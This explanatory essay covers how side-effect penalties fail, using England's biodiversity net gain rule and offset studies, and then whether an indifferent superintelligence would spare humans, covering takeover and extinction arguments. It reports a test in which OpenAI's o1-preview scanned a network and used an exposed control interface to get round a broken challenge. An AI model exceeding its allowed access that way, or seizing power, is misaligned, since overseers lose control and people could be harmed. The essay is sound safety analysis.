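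People also lose track of slow changes. *Importance of Baseline Specification in Evaluating Conservation Interventions* (Bull, Gordon and colleagues, 2014) describes "shifting baseline syndrome", an idea from the 1990s. Each generation of conservationists takes the wildlife of its early years as normal and so misses the longer decline. If the bird index had fallen by the same percentage each year, someone who started birdwatching in 1970 would have seen it drop from 100 to about 62 by 1997. Someone who started in 1997 would have taken 62 as normal and seen it drop to 38. Each would have seen a 38% loss, although the full decline was 62%. Bull and colleagues call the idea a conjecture, but the arithmetic holds for any rule that resets its baseline.

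A fixed baseline solves this problem. A rule that allowed the index to fall no more than 10% below its 1970 level would have penalized a steady decline from the sixth year onwards. But even 1970 is late, because intensification was already under way in the 1950s.

### Compared with which countryside?

The countryside of 1970 was already man-made, and without farming most of it would have become woodland and lost its open-country birds. An inaction baseline can therefore make a farm that protects those birds look worse than one that doesn't.

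Suppose a parish had 100 pairs of corn buntings, which need open fields, and 20 pairs of blackcaps, which nest in woods and scrub. The table shows three possible outcomes after 54 years. The last two columns add up the differences in both species, counting gains and losses alike.

| Outcome | Corn buntings | Blackcaps | Difference from 1970 | Difference from inaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful farming | 90 | 25 | 15 | 265 |
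| Intensive farming | 15 | 30 | 95 | 185 |
| Abandoned land | 0 | 200 | 280 | 0 |

Careful farming does the least harm when measured against 1970, but the most when measured against inaction, because it keeps the parish furthest from becoming a wood. Neither baseline is wrong, since people disagree about whether they would rather have corn buntings or a wood.

The inaction baseline is different for a single farm. If one farmer stopped working, a neighbour would probably rent the land and farm it intensively. The buntings would disappear anyway, so the measure would not penalize the farmer for losing them. The same reasoning applies to every other farmer in the parish, so the measure would penalize none of them for a decline they caused together.

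In a model by Bull and colleagues, the same biodiversity offset could achieve "no net loss" or fail to, depending on the baseline. Offsets are gains in nature that a developer provides elsewhere to make up for damage. The model keeps offset sites in constant condition while the surrounding wildlife declines, stays level or recovers over 100 years. No net loss was harder to achieve against a fixed baseline where wildlife was already declining. When the baseline was a future without development, it was possible only where wildlife was declining, because a site in constant condition eventually compares well with one that would have deteriorated. A simulation of grassland around Melbourne gave similar results.

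### Adding up gains and losses

A measure also has to combine changes in different species. Suppose two species each start with an index of 100.

| Change | Geometric mean | Sum of all changes | Sum of losses | Lowest index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One halves, one doubles | 100 | 150 | 50 | 50 |
| Both fall by a quarter | 75 | 50 | 50 | 75 |
| Both double | 200 | 200 | 0 | 200 |

A penalty based on the geometric mean would be zero if one species halved and another doubled, because the two changes cancel out, as they do in the farmland bird index. An optimizer could keep replacing partridges with woodpigeons without penalty, as long as neither disappeared.

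The sum of all changes detects that trade, but it counts the doubling as twice as harmful as the halving. It also gives its worst score to a countryside where both species have doubled. This is a serious flaw if the birds are recovering from an earlier decline, though a doubling of black-grass or nitrate would be harmful.

Counting only losses avoids penalizing a recovery, but it can give the collapse of one species the same score as a mild decline in two. The lowest species index shows the collapse but leaves out changes in the other species. A designer would do better to track the lowest index alongside an average than to rely on either alone.

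Relative reachability, which measures the states an agent can no longer reach, would give yet another result. A bird population that has fallen by 62% may still recover, as the grassland plants at Rothamsted did. If every earlier state remained reachable, the simplest version of the measure would assign no penalty to the whole decline. It would assign one only when a species could no longer return. A version that penalizes slower routes would assign a penalty earlier, but a smaller one for a more capable agent. An AI that could breed and release partridges quickly would get a smaller penalty for losing them than a farmer who couldn't, even if the AI never released any.

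Attainable utility preservation, which measures changes in how well an agent could achieve a set of auxiliary goals, would penalize a farmer for buying a combine harvester, because the machine makes many goals easier to achieve. It would penalize the loss of turtle doves only if one of the auxiliary goals depended on them.

### What a bird count leaves out

None of these choices helps with a feature that the measure doesn't include. A penalty based on birds would not have detected the shared cytoplasm in American corn in 1970, or nitrous oxide, which does no direct harm to partridges.

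Penalizing only one kind of damage can make other kinds worse. To keep its bird score up, a farm might sow seed-bearing plants on a tenth of its land and apply extra nitrogen to the rest to protect the harvest. The birds would have more food, but more nitrate would reach the river. The reasoning behind Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem implies that the optimizer shifts the damage to whatever the penalty omits.

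### England's biodiversity net gain rule

England has put a general side-effect rule into law. Since early 2024, most new building developments have had to increase the biodiversity value of the habitats they affect by at least 10%. Developers must maintain the gain for at least 30 years, according to the University of Oxford's *A snapshot of the performance of Biodiversity Net Gain in England* (2025).

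Rampling, zu Ermgassen and colleagues (2023), in *Achieving biodiversity net gain by addressing governance gaps underpinning ecological compensation policies*, explain the calculation. A consultant divides the site into patches of habitat and gives each one a value in biodiversity units:

units = area × distinctiveness × condition × strategic significance

Distinctiveness reflects the type of habitat, condition reflects its quality, and strategic significance reflects whether local plans identify its location as valuable for nature. The consultant also discounts new habitats for difficulty and delay. Chalk and limestone grassland is hard to create, so its units count for a third as much as those of a habitat that is easy to create.

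Suppose a developer buys a 10-hectare arable field. The field scores 2 for distinctiveness and 1 for condition, so it is worth 20 units if we ignore strategic significance, and the finished site must have 22. The developer covers 7 hectares with houses and roads and promises flower-rich grassland on the other 3. If the grassland scores 4 for distinctiveness and 3 for condition, with a 30% discount for delay, it is worth 3 × 4 × 3 × 0.7, or 25.2 units. The project passes, although 70% of the open land has gone and the site no longer has room for lapwings that need a large field.

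Real projects show the same pattern. Rampling and colleagues cite a 2021 study of councils that adopted such rules early, which found a 20% gain in units alongside a 34% loss of green space. They add that at most the final 10% of units can count as improving nature, since the rest only replace what the building work destroyed.

Research summarised by the University of Oxford shows that the metric's units are also an ineffective proxy for wider biodiversity, including invertebrates. The summary recommends monitoring species as well. Developers and landowners have favoured habitats that are quick and easy to create, such as grassland, over woods and wetlands.

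The rule changed several times in 2026. Defra's announcement *Biodiversity Net Gain* (2026) sets out changes that took effect on 6 August. Sites of up to 0.2 hectares are now exempt, as are temporary developments lasting up to five years, unless they harm a priority habitat, one the government lists as especially important. The government also abolished an exemption for people who build their own homes. *BNG for TCPA developments*, by the law firm CMS, explains that for small developments still covered by the rule, developers may now buy gains elsewhere without first trying to provide them on site, although buying credits from the government remains a last resort.

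Since 2 November, the rule has also covered major infrastructure such as large energy and transport projects, according to Defra's guidance for those developers, *Biodiversity net gain* (2026). A few days earlier, the government had announced an exemption for housing on previously developed land of up to 1.5 hectares. In *UK Government weakens biodiversity rules in favour of developers* (2026), the RSPB objects that such land can be rich in wildlife, citing a former oil refinery at Canvey Wick with 3,200 species. That site is far larger than 1.5 hectares, but the point about old industrial land is sound.

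### Do developers comply?

Many developers never enter the system. The Wildlife Trusts' *BNG Myth Busters Briefing* (2026), from a group of conservation charities, reports an analysis of 101,728 planning applications from the rule's first year, 86% of which claimed an exemption. More than half of all applications used the "de minimis" exemption, which covers projects that affect less than 25 square metres of habitat.

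The government had expected many exemptions. Defra's *Reflections on biodiversity net gain 9 months after going live* (2024) says that household extensions make up most planning applications and are rightly exempt. But Planning Portal's *Biodiversity Net Gain*, from the website that collects the applications, excludes household extensions from its figures, yet more than 75% of the remaining applicants still said each month that the rule did not apply to them.

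Exemption claims on large sites are harder to explain. The *BNG Market Report* (2025), by the environmental economics consultancy eftec, found that about 40% of developments over half a hectare claimed the de minimis exemption, and calls this "not credible" in all but a few cases. Some of these sites may have been mostly tarmac, but eftec notes that nobody collects data on the reasons for claims, so honest claims can't be distinguished from dishonest ones.

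Rampling and colleagues examined 152 projects that did calculate their units, in six councils that had adopted similar rules early. They estimated that 27% of the units were at high risk of never appearing. These units came from good-quality habitats that developers had promised on their own sites, where councils were unlikely to check or enforce anything. A fifth of applications contained a simple error in the calculation, and councils approved half of those.

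The result depends heavily on condition. If the grassland in the example above ended up in poor condition, scoring 1 instead of 3, it would be worth at most 12 units, and the promised gain would become a loss of at least 40%.

Housing developers have a poor record of keeping older ecological promises. The University of Oxford's *Lost Nature* reports that a survey of 42 housing estates in five planning areas found only 53% of the ecological features that the planning conditions required. According to the University of Sheffield's *New housing developments failing to protect wildlife*, 83% of the hedgehog highways, the gaps that let hedgehogs pass between gardens, were missing, and so were all of the bug boxes. The survey shows what builders did when nobody checked, but not how well the 10% rule works, because the estates got planning permission before the rule became compulsory.

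Gains on other people's land are easier to verify, because landowners must sign a legal agreement and enter the site on a public register. By September 2025 landowners had registered 112 projects covering more than 4,000 hectares. But developers had bought less than 2% of the registered land by June that year. Most of the demand went to gains on developers' own sites, which were the hardest to check, partly because so many developers could meet the 10% requirement there.

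### Do offsets prevent net loss?

Other countries have used offsets for longer. zu Ermgassen, Baker and colleagues (2019), in *The ecological outcomes of biodiversity offsets under "no net loss" policies*, searched 15,715 articles and found only 32 studies that observed what happened to nature. These studies reported no net loss for about a third of the policies and individual offsets, mostly those in wetlands. The usual explanation for success was that the offset was much larger than the damaged area.

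Two thirds of the world's offsets are in forests, where they did worse. None of the four studies of forest habitats or species found that offsets had prevented a net loss. The evidence is thin, since the 32 studies came from five countries and covered about 2% of the known area of offsets. Most also measured success by area, so a hectare of young trees can count as replacing a hectare of old forest even if it doesn't support the same species.

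zu Ermgassen and colleagues found no evidence of success for "avoided loss" offsets, in which a developer pays to protect existing habitat that others might have cleared. Suppose a developer clears 10 hectares of woodland and protects another 50. If people would otherwise have cleared 10 of those 50, the account balances. If they would have cleared only one, the true result is a loss of 9 hectares. The World Economic Forum (2019) published a summary of the review which suggests that this often happened, because the protected land was never under much threat.

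Even when the prediction is right, the total falls from 60 hectares to 50. The offset counts as no net loss only because the total would have fallen to 50 anyway. In *Locking in loss*, Maron, Bull and colleagues examine Australian policies that assume such decline, and ask, "no net loss compared to what?" If officials assume that half of the 10 hectares at the damaged site would have disappeared anyway, the developer has to replace only 5. Pannell Discussions' *Environmental offsets 5* (2025) warns that whatever rate of decline officials assume for that site will become the reality.

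England avoids this problem by comparing each site with its condition before development. Rampling and colleagues think this makes real gains more likely, and note that the same approach has worked in American wetland rules.

### What a better measure would need

A side-effect measure could use a fixed baseline as well as a moving one. A moving baseline, meaning what would have happened anyway, avoids blaming an optimizer for a drought, while a fixed baseline catches slow decline. OECD's *Biodiversity offsets* recommends giving priority to absolute goals over relative ones. But somebody has to choose the year for a fixed baseline, and using one penalizes an optimizer for changes it didn't cause, such as the disease that killed greenfinches. It also discourages some changes that people would welcome.

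One option is to set separate limits for irreplaceable features, because an average lets new grassland offset the loss of an ancient wood. In a talk summary published by EIANZ, an Australian and New Zealand institute for environmental professionals, Martine Maron argues that irreplaceable biodiversity "simply cannot be lost". A strict limit will sometimes block a project that would have done more good than harm. It also means a list is needed again, this time of irreplaceable features.

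**Independent measurement.** In England, developers pay the consultants who assess the habitat on their sites, and even experts often disagree about a habitat's type and condition. Councils lack the money for independent inspectors. Inspectors needn't visit every site, but if visits are rare, fines must be large to deter developers from breaking the rules. If omitting a hedge saves £10,000 and inspectors check one site in ten, the fine has to exceed £100,000 for planting the hedge to be cheaper on average. In Bull and colleagues' models, uncertainty about compliance affected the outcome more than uncertainty about how wildlife would change.

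A farmer who turns a wheat field into meadow and sells the biodiversity units to a builder creates habitat, but somebody may plough land elsewhere to replace the wheat. The English biodiversity metric counts the meadow but not the lost harvest or its effects elsewhere. Including this displacement would require a model of how markets respond, and estimates of its size vary so widely that the result might depend more on the choice of model than on the habitat created.

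### Would these lessons carry over to AI agents?

The best reason for doubt is that many of the English failures come from poor enforcement. A builder leaves out a hedge because planting it costs money and nobody checks. If a side-effect penalty is part of an AI agent's reward, a program can calculate it for every action, and the agent can't simply declare itself exempt.

This weakens the case for copying England's inspectors, but not the lessons about baselines and averages. The plans that developers submitted already included the 34% loss of green space, so the loss didn't depend on anyone breaking a promise. An agent that complied perfectly with the same formula would produce the same result. It might lose even more green space, because it could search far more site plans than a builder could to find one that scores well.

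AI agents can also act much faster than farmers. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions a day, and each one reduces some feature by 0.01%, which is too little to trigger a penalty that compares each state only with the previous one. The feature would fall by 62% in less than ten days. A fixed baseline would matter more for such an agent than it did for farming. Volunteers who count once a year could not keep up, so other software would have to measure the feature.

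## Would a powerful AI indifferent to people leave them alone?

A side-effect penalty protects people only if designers manage to build it into the AI. If they fail, an AI far more capable than any government could pursue a target that gives no weight to people. *But why would the AI kill us?* (Soares, 2023) argues that such an AI would kill everyone without any hostility toward them. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, quotes one of the institute's founders, Eliezer Yudkowsky: "you are made of atoms which it can use for something else."

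### The argument from indifference

The argument has five steps.

1. The AI's target has no term for people, so they are an unvalued feature.
2. More energy, matter or space would always raise the target at least slightly.
3. People use land, energy and matter, and they might interfere with the AI's plans.
4. The AI is strong enough to remove people for less than it would gain.
5. It therefore removes them, or changes their surroundings so much that they die.

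If the third step is right, people compete with the optimizer's target, and an optimizer pushes a competing feature to its minimum, which for a population is zero.

Soares considers the objection that the Sun and the asteroids hold far more energy than anything alive on Earth. He replies that an indifferent AI wouldn't have to choose between them. It would burn the plants and animals too, as long as they yielded more energy than it used to collect them. Soares recalls, from memory, that burning a square metre of the living world yields about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight on the same area. If that is right, the gain would be tiny, because burning all of it would yield only as much energy as the Sun puts out in less than half a millisecond.

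People could also die without the AI touching them. If it surrounded the Sun with energy collectors (a Dyson sphere), Earth would freeze. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, commenting on Soares's post, thinks pollution from very rapid industrial growth is a more plausible cause of death.

Soares also argues that such an AI would have a reason to remove people even if they used no resources. People who have built one superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, could build another, which might become a serious rival to the first. He expects killing people would be easier for the AI than guarding against them forever.

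### Earth's share of the Sun

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky answers people who think Earth is too small to be worth taking. Earth's radius is about 6.4 million metres, and it is about 150 billion metres from the Sun. Its share of the Sun's light is the area of its disc divided by the area of a sphere that size around the Sun:

π × (6.4 × 10⁶)² / (4π × (1.5 × 10¹¹)²) ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

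An AI that left a gap in its Dyson sphere for Earth would lose about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's output. Yudkowsky compares this with asking Bernard Arnault, whose fortune he puts at $170 billion, for $77. Arnault could easily afford it, but that gives him no reason to pay. An indifferent AI would likewise face a small loss and no gain, so making the loss smaller would not change its choice.

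Keeping people alive could take much less than all the sunlight that reaches Earth. A human body uses about 100 watts, so eight billion people use 800 gigawatts, roughly one part in 200,000 of that sunlight. Growing their food takes more, because plants capture only a little of the light. Yudkowsky argues that an AI that wanted people alive could keep them alive in a far smaller solar system.

All this assumes the AI always has a use for more energy. Yudkowsky argues that companies will build such AIs because persistence makes an AI good at hard problems. He cites a 2024 test of OpenAI's o1-preview, in which the model had to break into a program and retrieve hidden text. But the program would not start because of a fault in the test. The model scanned the network, found a control interface the testers had left exposed, and used it to start a new copy of the program with a command to print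 the text.

The episode shows that the model was persistent, but not that it would seek unlimited resources, since more computers would not have improved its score once it had the text. Yudkowsky also argues that training is likely to produce an AI with many goals, and that if even one of them is open-ended, the AI will have a use for any extra energy. An AI with modest goals might even build a less modest AI to do its work. Both claims are plausible, but they are predictions about AIs much more powerful than the one in the test.

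### How much concern would be enough?

Christiano doubts that a powerful AI would be completely indifferent. He estimates that killing everyone would increase its resources by between one part in a billion and one part in a trillion. Sparing people would mainly slow the AI down, because it would have to build its industry more slowly to keep Earth habitable. He guesses that the delay would be about a month.

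Delay matters to an ambitious AI because the expansion of the universe keeps carrying galaxies out of reach. If the reachable resources shrank steadily over ten billion years, a year's delay would lose one part in ten billion, and a month's delay about one part in 120 billion.

Because sparing people would take such a small share of an AI's resources, even a very weak preference could decide whether they live. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year, and Christiano says people would spend more than that on many things they hardly care about, such as treating fictional characters well. He sees many ways an AI could come to care slightly about the civilization that made it, and knows of no convincing account of AI psychology that rules them out.

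In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt roughly estimates an 85% chance that AIs which seized power would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive, and a 20% chance that a slight motive would not be enough. Together these give about a 70% chance that the AIs would have a slight motive and that it would be enough. A commenter on the post put the chance of even slight concern at no more than 10 to 15%. Both people's estimates are guesses, and nobody has data that would settle the difference.

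Slight concern for people is also more likely to protect them if the AI gets diminishing returns from resources. Suppose the AI can reach a billion galaxies and must give up one to spare Earth. If each galaxy adds one point to its score, people's survival must be worth more than a point to it, which is more than anything it could do with an entire galaxy. If its score is instead the natural logarithm of the number of galaxies, giving up one lowers the score by only about a billionth of a point, so valuing people's survival at a thousandth of a point would be more than enough.

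Greenblatt lists other cases where it would fail. An AI might be impatient. If it valued each year's results 10% less than the previous year's, a month's delay would reduce the value of everything it expected to achieve by about 0.9%, which is millions of times more than a billionth. Several AIs might also be racing one another, and any that slowed down for people's sake would lose its share to the rest. Christiano considers conflict between AIs the most likely reason for humanity to die after an AI takeover.

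Replying to Christiano, Soares grants that an AI might well care slightly about something resembling people, but says it might then replace people with a version it liked better, which he would not count as survival. He also says his post was only about an AI with no concern for people at all. Their main disagreement is therefore over how likely such an AI is, and the sunlight calculation can't be used to determine that.

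Yudkowsky and Soares give a longer reply in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. If an AI devoted a billionth of the universe to "free people getting what they want", it might grant every wish until somebody wished for humanity's destruction. Or it might hold people to 2020s values forever, or count all animals as people and build a paradise for nematode worms, the most numerous animals. Yudkowsky and Soares use these examples to illustrate that many kinds of slight concern would not help people, and they expect the reality to be stranger.

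The examples show that slight concern can go badly wrong, but not that it usually would. An AI could ask people what they wanted, and if they hated the result, it could try something else or leave them alone. An AI that listened in this way wouldn't need a complete theory of human values to avoid killing the people it was helping. It is harder to know whether training would produce this kind of concern.

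### Trade and property

People might also survive by being useful to the AI. Two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. Yudkowsky illustrates this with two countries that make hot dogs and buns. Working alone, the more productive country needs 26 hours to make what it wants and the other needs 50. If each makes more of what it produces relatively well and they trade, they need only 25 and 45 hours.

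That calculation assumes that both countries go on existing. It shows that trading with a neighbour can be better than ignoring it, but doesn't compare trading with taking its land. Suppose people use Earth's sunlight to make goods that an AI values at 5, while the AI could use the same sunlight to make goods worth 100. The AI would gain 5 by trading and 100 by taking the sunlight. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* makes the same point about the conditions for gains from trade, and a commenter there adds that a superintelligence could force people to produce whatever it wanted.

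Most of the horse population disappeared after cars took over its work, and Soares says the remaining horses are alive because some people like them. Cows are still numerous because nobody can yet turn the matter they are made of into something more useful. In *Resources for Chapter 5*, another part of the book's supplement, he and Yudkowsky say that people are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem. In the terms used for farming, people would be a supporting feature only until the AI found a substitute.

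In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), a podcast interview with Daniel Filan, Assadi argues that AIs could have a reason to leave people alone even if people were not useful to them. Assadi, who works for Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI labs, would give advanced AIs the right to earn wages and own property, while people live on income from land and companies. If some AIs then seized everything people owned, other AIs would worry that they might be next and would have less reason to work or invest.

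Assadi compares this with Alaska, whose property is worth about a trillion dollars. The other 49 states could change the Constitution and divide that property among themselves, but their own would then be less secure. After the Bolsheviks confiscated most of Russia's land and factories, industrial output fell by about 80% and the grain harvest by 40%.

Filan objects that AIs could treat owners who still produce something differently from people, who no longer would. Assadi replies that every AI will eventually become obsolete too, so none would want a rule that lets productive owners rob unproductive ones. Filan suggests that AIs may be much easier to upgrade than people, in which case they might never need to worry about becoming obsolete.

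Assadi's argument has some force in a world with many AIs of different abilities, none of them dominant. It gives little reason to expect restraint from a single AI that has nothing to fear from the others. Groups of people have also respected property among themselves while taking it from outsiders. Yudkowsky mentions Europeans in the Americas, who could have traded with the inhabitants but often gained more by taking their land.

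### Other observers

An AI might also spare people because of how others would respond. Greenblatt suggests that it might one day meet aliens who would reward it for having kept people alive. The AI might also suspect that more powerful beings were simulating its world to see how it behaved.

Caution could be worthwhile even if such observers were very unlikely. Suppose sparing people takes up a billionth of the AI's resources, and there is one chance in 100 million that an observer would take half of its resources for killing them. The expected loss from killing them is five billionths, so the AI does better by sparing them. But an observer might reward ruthlessness. The case for caution depends on how much more likely the first kind of observer is than the second, and nobody has a good way to estimate that.

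Christiano also takes seriously an idea called evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), which holds that an AI should help others partly because its choice is evidence about what similar minds far away will choose. Soares says the idea has looked like mumbo-jumbo whenever he has examined it. He finds it plausible that an AI would store the contents of people's brains and sell them to aliens, but doubts that anyone who hopes an AI will leave them alone has this in mind.

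### What nature reserves show

Humans have more power over other species than any animal before them, yet they leave some land to wildlife on purpose. In August 2026, protected areas covered 17.36% of the world's land and inland waters and 9.81% of the ocean, according to Protected Planet's *Discover the world's protected and conserved areas* (2026). Other places managed in ways that conserve nature raise the totals to 18.45% and 10.03%.

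The true figure for land may be higher. FIU News' *Nearly 27% of Earth's land is managed for conservation* (2026) describes a *Nature* study that added national and local reserves missing from the official count. Governments agreed in 2022 to protect 30% of land and sea by 2030. According to Together for the Ocean's *New analysis finds protecting 30% of the planet by 2030 remains within reach* (2026), governments' current commitments would bring the official totals to about 27% of land and 12% of the ocean.

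Conservation on that scale would cost $100 billion to $180 billion a year, Together for the Ocean says, and the world does not yet spend that much. International funding has risen since 2022 but is still $4 billion a year short, according to a report that HAC for Nature and People, a coalition of governments, has publicized. Christiano's $100 implies a world income of about $100 trillion, so the full cost would be between 0.1% and 0.18% of it. Even $1 billion a year would be a hundred-thousandth of world income, which is ten thousand times the top of Christiano's range for the share of resources needed to spare people, a billionth.

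These figures support Christiano, because they show a powerful species making much larger sacrifices for creatures that mostly can't do anything for it in return. But reserves exist because some people value what is in them, so the figures are evidence about an optimizer that cares slightly and provide little evidence about one that doesn't care at all. Places and species that hardly anyone values are better evidence about that case. For example, land that farmers no longer need stays wild without protection only until somebody finds a use for it.

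Reserves also protect less than their area suggests. Together for the Ocean's *The Ocean Protection Gap Report 2026* (2026) classes only 3.5% of the ocean as effectively protected, about a third of the area governments have designated. The Protected Planet (2024) report found that only 8.52% of land was both protected and connected to other protected land. Many animals need these connections to move between habitats. The report also found too little information to tell whether reserves achieve their aims. The shrinking insect catches from Krefeld came from nature reserves too, although the weather may explain much of the decline.

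The 30% target is itself a proxy. Klimmek (2026) notes that the target's headline measure is the area covered, while reporting on effectiveness is optional. A government can therefore make as much official progress by protecting remote land that nobody wants as by protecting a forest that loggers are about to clear. Campaign for Nature's *30x30 Assessment* (2026) puts protection of key biodiversity areas, the sites that matter most for nature, at only 52%.

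In *Won't AI want to keep us happy and healthy*, Yudkowsky and Soares call the human urge to conserve nature spotty. People campaign for pandas, while the giant earwig and the gastric-brooding frog died out with little notice. Many people would happily eliminate malaria mosquitoes, or alter the flies whose larvae eat their way out of living animals. An AI that wanted to preserve humanity might likewise want to change us, and might create people who can't feel lonely or have no music.

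Chickens are a more troubling comparison than pandas. Most people would rather chickens didn't suffer, but they care more about cheap meat. Chickens survive in enormous numbers, but many are too heavy to walk well. An optimizer's slight concern for a creature may do little to protect it if the optimizer has a much stronger preference about what to do with it.

### Where the comparison fails

Much of nature survives because people lack the ability to exploit it. Most of the deep seabed remains unmined because mining it still costs too much. A more capable optimizer would find more places worth exploiting, so the wildlife that remains today may make indifference look safer than it is.

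People also depend on ecosystems for clean water, pollination and much else, so some conservation is self-interested. An AI that ran on electricity and built its own machines would need few of these things. This too makes the human record a poor reason for optimism about an indifferent AI.

More encouragingly, people can negotiate with an AI, at least while it still needs something from them, whereas a turtle dove can't explain what it needs or offer a farmer a bargain. But people can also build a rival AI, which gives the first AI a reason to fear them.

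The most important difference is that developers train language models on human writing, which is full of concern for other people, and then usually reward helpful, considerate answers. As the earlier calculation showed, training that keeps a model close to its starting point preserves traits that don't affect the reward, so some of that concern might last. It might also fade if later training rewarded ruthlessness, or if AIs that didn't care about people outcompeted those that did. Yudkowsky and Soares warn that considerate behaviour in training reveals little about what an AI would do once it could reshape the world. Their warning is a reason to doubt present models, but it doesn't make indifference the most likely result.

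### Extinction, loss of control and altered survival

An AI with a slight wish to keep people alive might not leave them their planet. Greenblatt ranks several possibilities by how much the AI would have to give up for each.

| Outcome | What happens to people | Cost to the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Nobody survives | None |
| Survival as software | Computers run copies of people's minds | Perhaps a trillionth of its resources |
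| Survival in shelters | People live in enclosed habitats on a ruined Earth | More than software, less than preserving Earth |
| Earth preserved | People live on Earth but no longer control their future | Probably less than a billionth |

An AI with weaker concern for people might stop further up the table. Some kinds of survival may also be no better than death. Greenblatt counts people as dead if an AI copies their minds against their will and destroys the originals, or rewires their brains so thoroughly that they become very different people, but would count someone who agreed to become software as a survivor.

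Greenblatt guesses that if misaligned AIs (AIs that act against their developers' intentions) seized power, the chance of human extinction would be about 25%. If humanity survived, about 35% of people would still die on average, so the expected toll is about half of everyone alive. Much of that risk comes from causes other than indifference, since AIs might kill people to win the struggle for power or because they wanted to harm or change them. Christiano puts the chance that billions of people would die after an AI takeover at about 50%, and thinks several other causes are more likely than AIs killing people for resources out of pure indifference.

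In every row of the table, people have lost control of their future. Soares cares most about that loss, because he hopes humanity will one day fill the universe with worthwhile lives, and he thinks it matters much less whether a few people survive in an alien zoo. A commenter on his post replied that most people care far more about whether they and their families will be killed. If an AI takeover would probably leave many people alive, the commenter argued, it would be deceptive to tell people they will almost certainly die. Soares rejected the charge. He thinks people are unlikely to survive confined to the solar system, and he expects almost every future in which an AI takes over to involve what they would ordinarily call death.
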